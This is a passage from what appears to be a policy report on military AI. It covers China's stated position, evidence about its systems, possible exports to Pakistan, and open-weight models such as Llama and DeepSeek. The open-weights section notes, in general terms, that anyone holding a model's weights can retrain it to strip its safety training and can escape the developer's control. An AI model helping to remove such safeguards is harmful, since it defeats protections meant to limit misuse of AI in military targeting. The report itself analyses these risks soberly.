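China's official position on human control is general. In a paper on military AI presented at the United Nations, China called for safety and control in its use and said that countries should use it in ways that serve the shared interests of humanity. The Belfer Center notes that China has not adopted formal principles like those of the United States or Britain. China has also stopped endorsing the REAIM summits' documents.

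Military writing is more ambitious. A 2019 article carried by the defence ministry describes systems that "autonomously carry out the cycle of reconnaissance, identification, strike, and evaluation" until they achieve their objectives. That is hard to reconcile with close human control of each strike. But an article in a defence newspaper is not an order to troops, and officers and engineers write about many weapons that their governments never build.

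The evidence about actual systems is mostly from laboratories, trade fairs and company announcements.

| Evidence | Stage it supports |
|---|---|
| Joint laboratory of the state company CETC and the internet firm Baidu for AI in command, 2018 | Research |
| Combat simulations that a university in Xi'an generated with a DeepSeek model | Research |
| CETC's simulator for predicting the effects of weapons, shown in Beijing in 2020 | Demonstration |
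| ChatBIT, a language model for military use | Demonstration |
| A combat vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that runs on DeepSeek, 2025 | Public unveiling |
| Decision aids for commanders of nuclear submarines | Reported installation, unconfirmed |

None of this shows that Chinese troops routinely use AI to choose targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, using public data up to 2024, classed Israel's Lavender and America's Project Maven as deployed but ChatBIT only as demonstrated. A 2020 Brookings study, quoted by Grantland and colleagues, found that outsiders could not judge with high confidence what China had fielded. China's AI industry has advanced enormously since then, so China may have fielded far more than is publicly known. Chinese law compels companies to cooperate with the security services on request, so a Chinese developer would find it much harder than Anthropic did to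 insist on its own terms.

### Chinese command systems abroad

Pakistan is the obvious place to look for Chinese exports because it received more than 60 percent of the arms China exported in 2020–24, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, and already flies Chinese armed drones. After the brief conflict with India in May 2025, Pakistani officials described a network that passed radar data from a surveillance aircraft to Chinese-made fighters, letting them approach with their own radars off. Pakistan reportedly developed the link between the Chinese and other equipment itself.

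That network shortened the time between detecting an aircraft and firing at it, as Maven does for ground targets. But sharing radar data doesn't require AI, and there is no good public evidence that China has supplied Pakistan with software that proposes targets. If China does supply it, the terms will probably be secret, as they were for the drones it sold to the UAE. Pakistan also has reason to want control of the code, because relying on Chinese updates for a command system could revive its old fear of a kill switch, even with a friendlier supplier.

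### Models that anyone can copy

A state with little money for software can start from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, and the developer can't see what they do with it, cut them off or recall it. A licence may forbid military use, but only a court with jurisdiction over the user can enforce it, and a foreign army will rarely be subject to one. Someone with the weights can also train the model further to undo its safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests.

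The best-known military case involves Llama, a family of models from the American company Meta. In a June 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, including some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, described adapting an early Llama model into ChatBIT. They intended it to process intelligence and answer questions that help officers make operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no permission, but it could do nothing about copies already in China. In the adoption model's terms, R, the cost of removing the constraint, was close to zero.

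In November 2024 Meta lifted its ban on military use of Llama for American defence agencies and their contractors. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list command and targeting among the uses of Defense Llama, a tool from the American company Scale AI. Two rival militaries thus had tools derived from Llama models, but only one had Meta's permission.

Newer Chinese projects don't need an American model. DeepSeek, whose models power Norinco's vehicle and the Xi'an simulations, publishes its weights, so other states can build on Chinese models as easily as Chinese researchers built on Llama. This requires no sale that an export office could stop or a journalist could trace. Kempkey and colleagues regard open-weight releases as one way smaller states and armed groups might obtain powerful AI, though they do not predict when.

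Open weights can also help a careful adopter, which can freeze one version, test it for months and know that nobody else will change it. A customer using a model on a company's servers cannot be sure of that. NATO gets this advantage by running models from Mistral and Meta on its own servers. A language model is also only part of a targeting tool. Refusals built into a chatbot would not have prevented Lavender's reported errors, which came from its training data and cut-off score, or the harm in Gaza, which depended on limits set by generals.

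### The three states compared

These states did not take over American constraints, so the fair baseline is what each did or promised before it used the new tools.

| | Human control | Testing | Targeting restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | Nominal in some units early in the Gaza war, by officers' accounts; the military denies it; present practice unknown | A sample check at first; no known retest when the cut-off changed | Partly dropped by order in October 2023; partly restored from November |
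| Ukraine | Unknown | Adapted to combat; measurement of false alarms unknown | Unknown |
| China | General commitment on paper; practice unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Israel's row looks worst partly because it is the fullest, and the empty cells for Ukraine and China are not evidence that those countries are more careful. Dozens of Israeli soldiers talked to reporters, even though Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission. Several newspapers also checked one another's work. Ukrainian officers have less reason to criticise their own side while Russia occupies part of their country, and a Chinese officer who spoke as freely as the Israelis did would face severe punishment.

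The table's cells for China would be hard to fill even with better access, because Chinese forces have not used these tools in a war. Israeli officers generally followed limits on civilian deaths, but the high command replaced those limits about seven hours after Hamas attacked. China could rewrite a rule as quickly on the first day of a war over Taiwan, even if the rule had held in every peacetime exercise.
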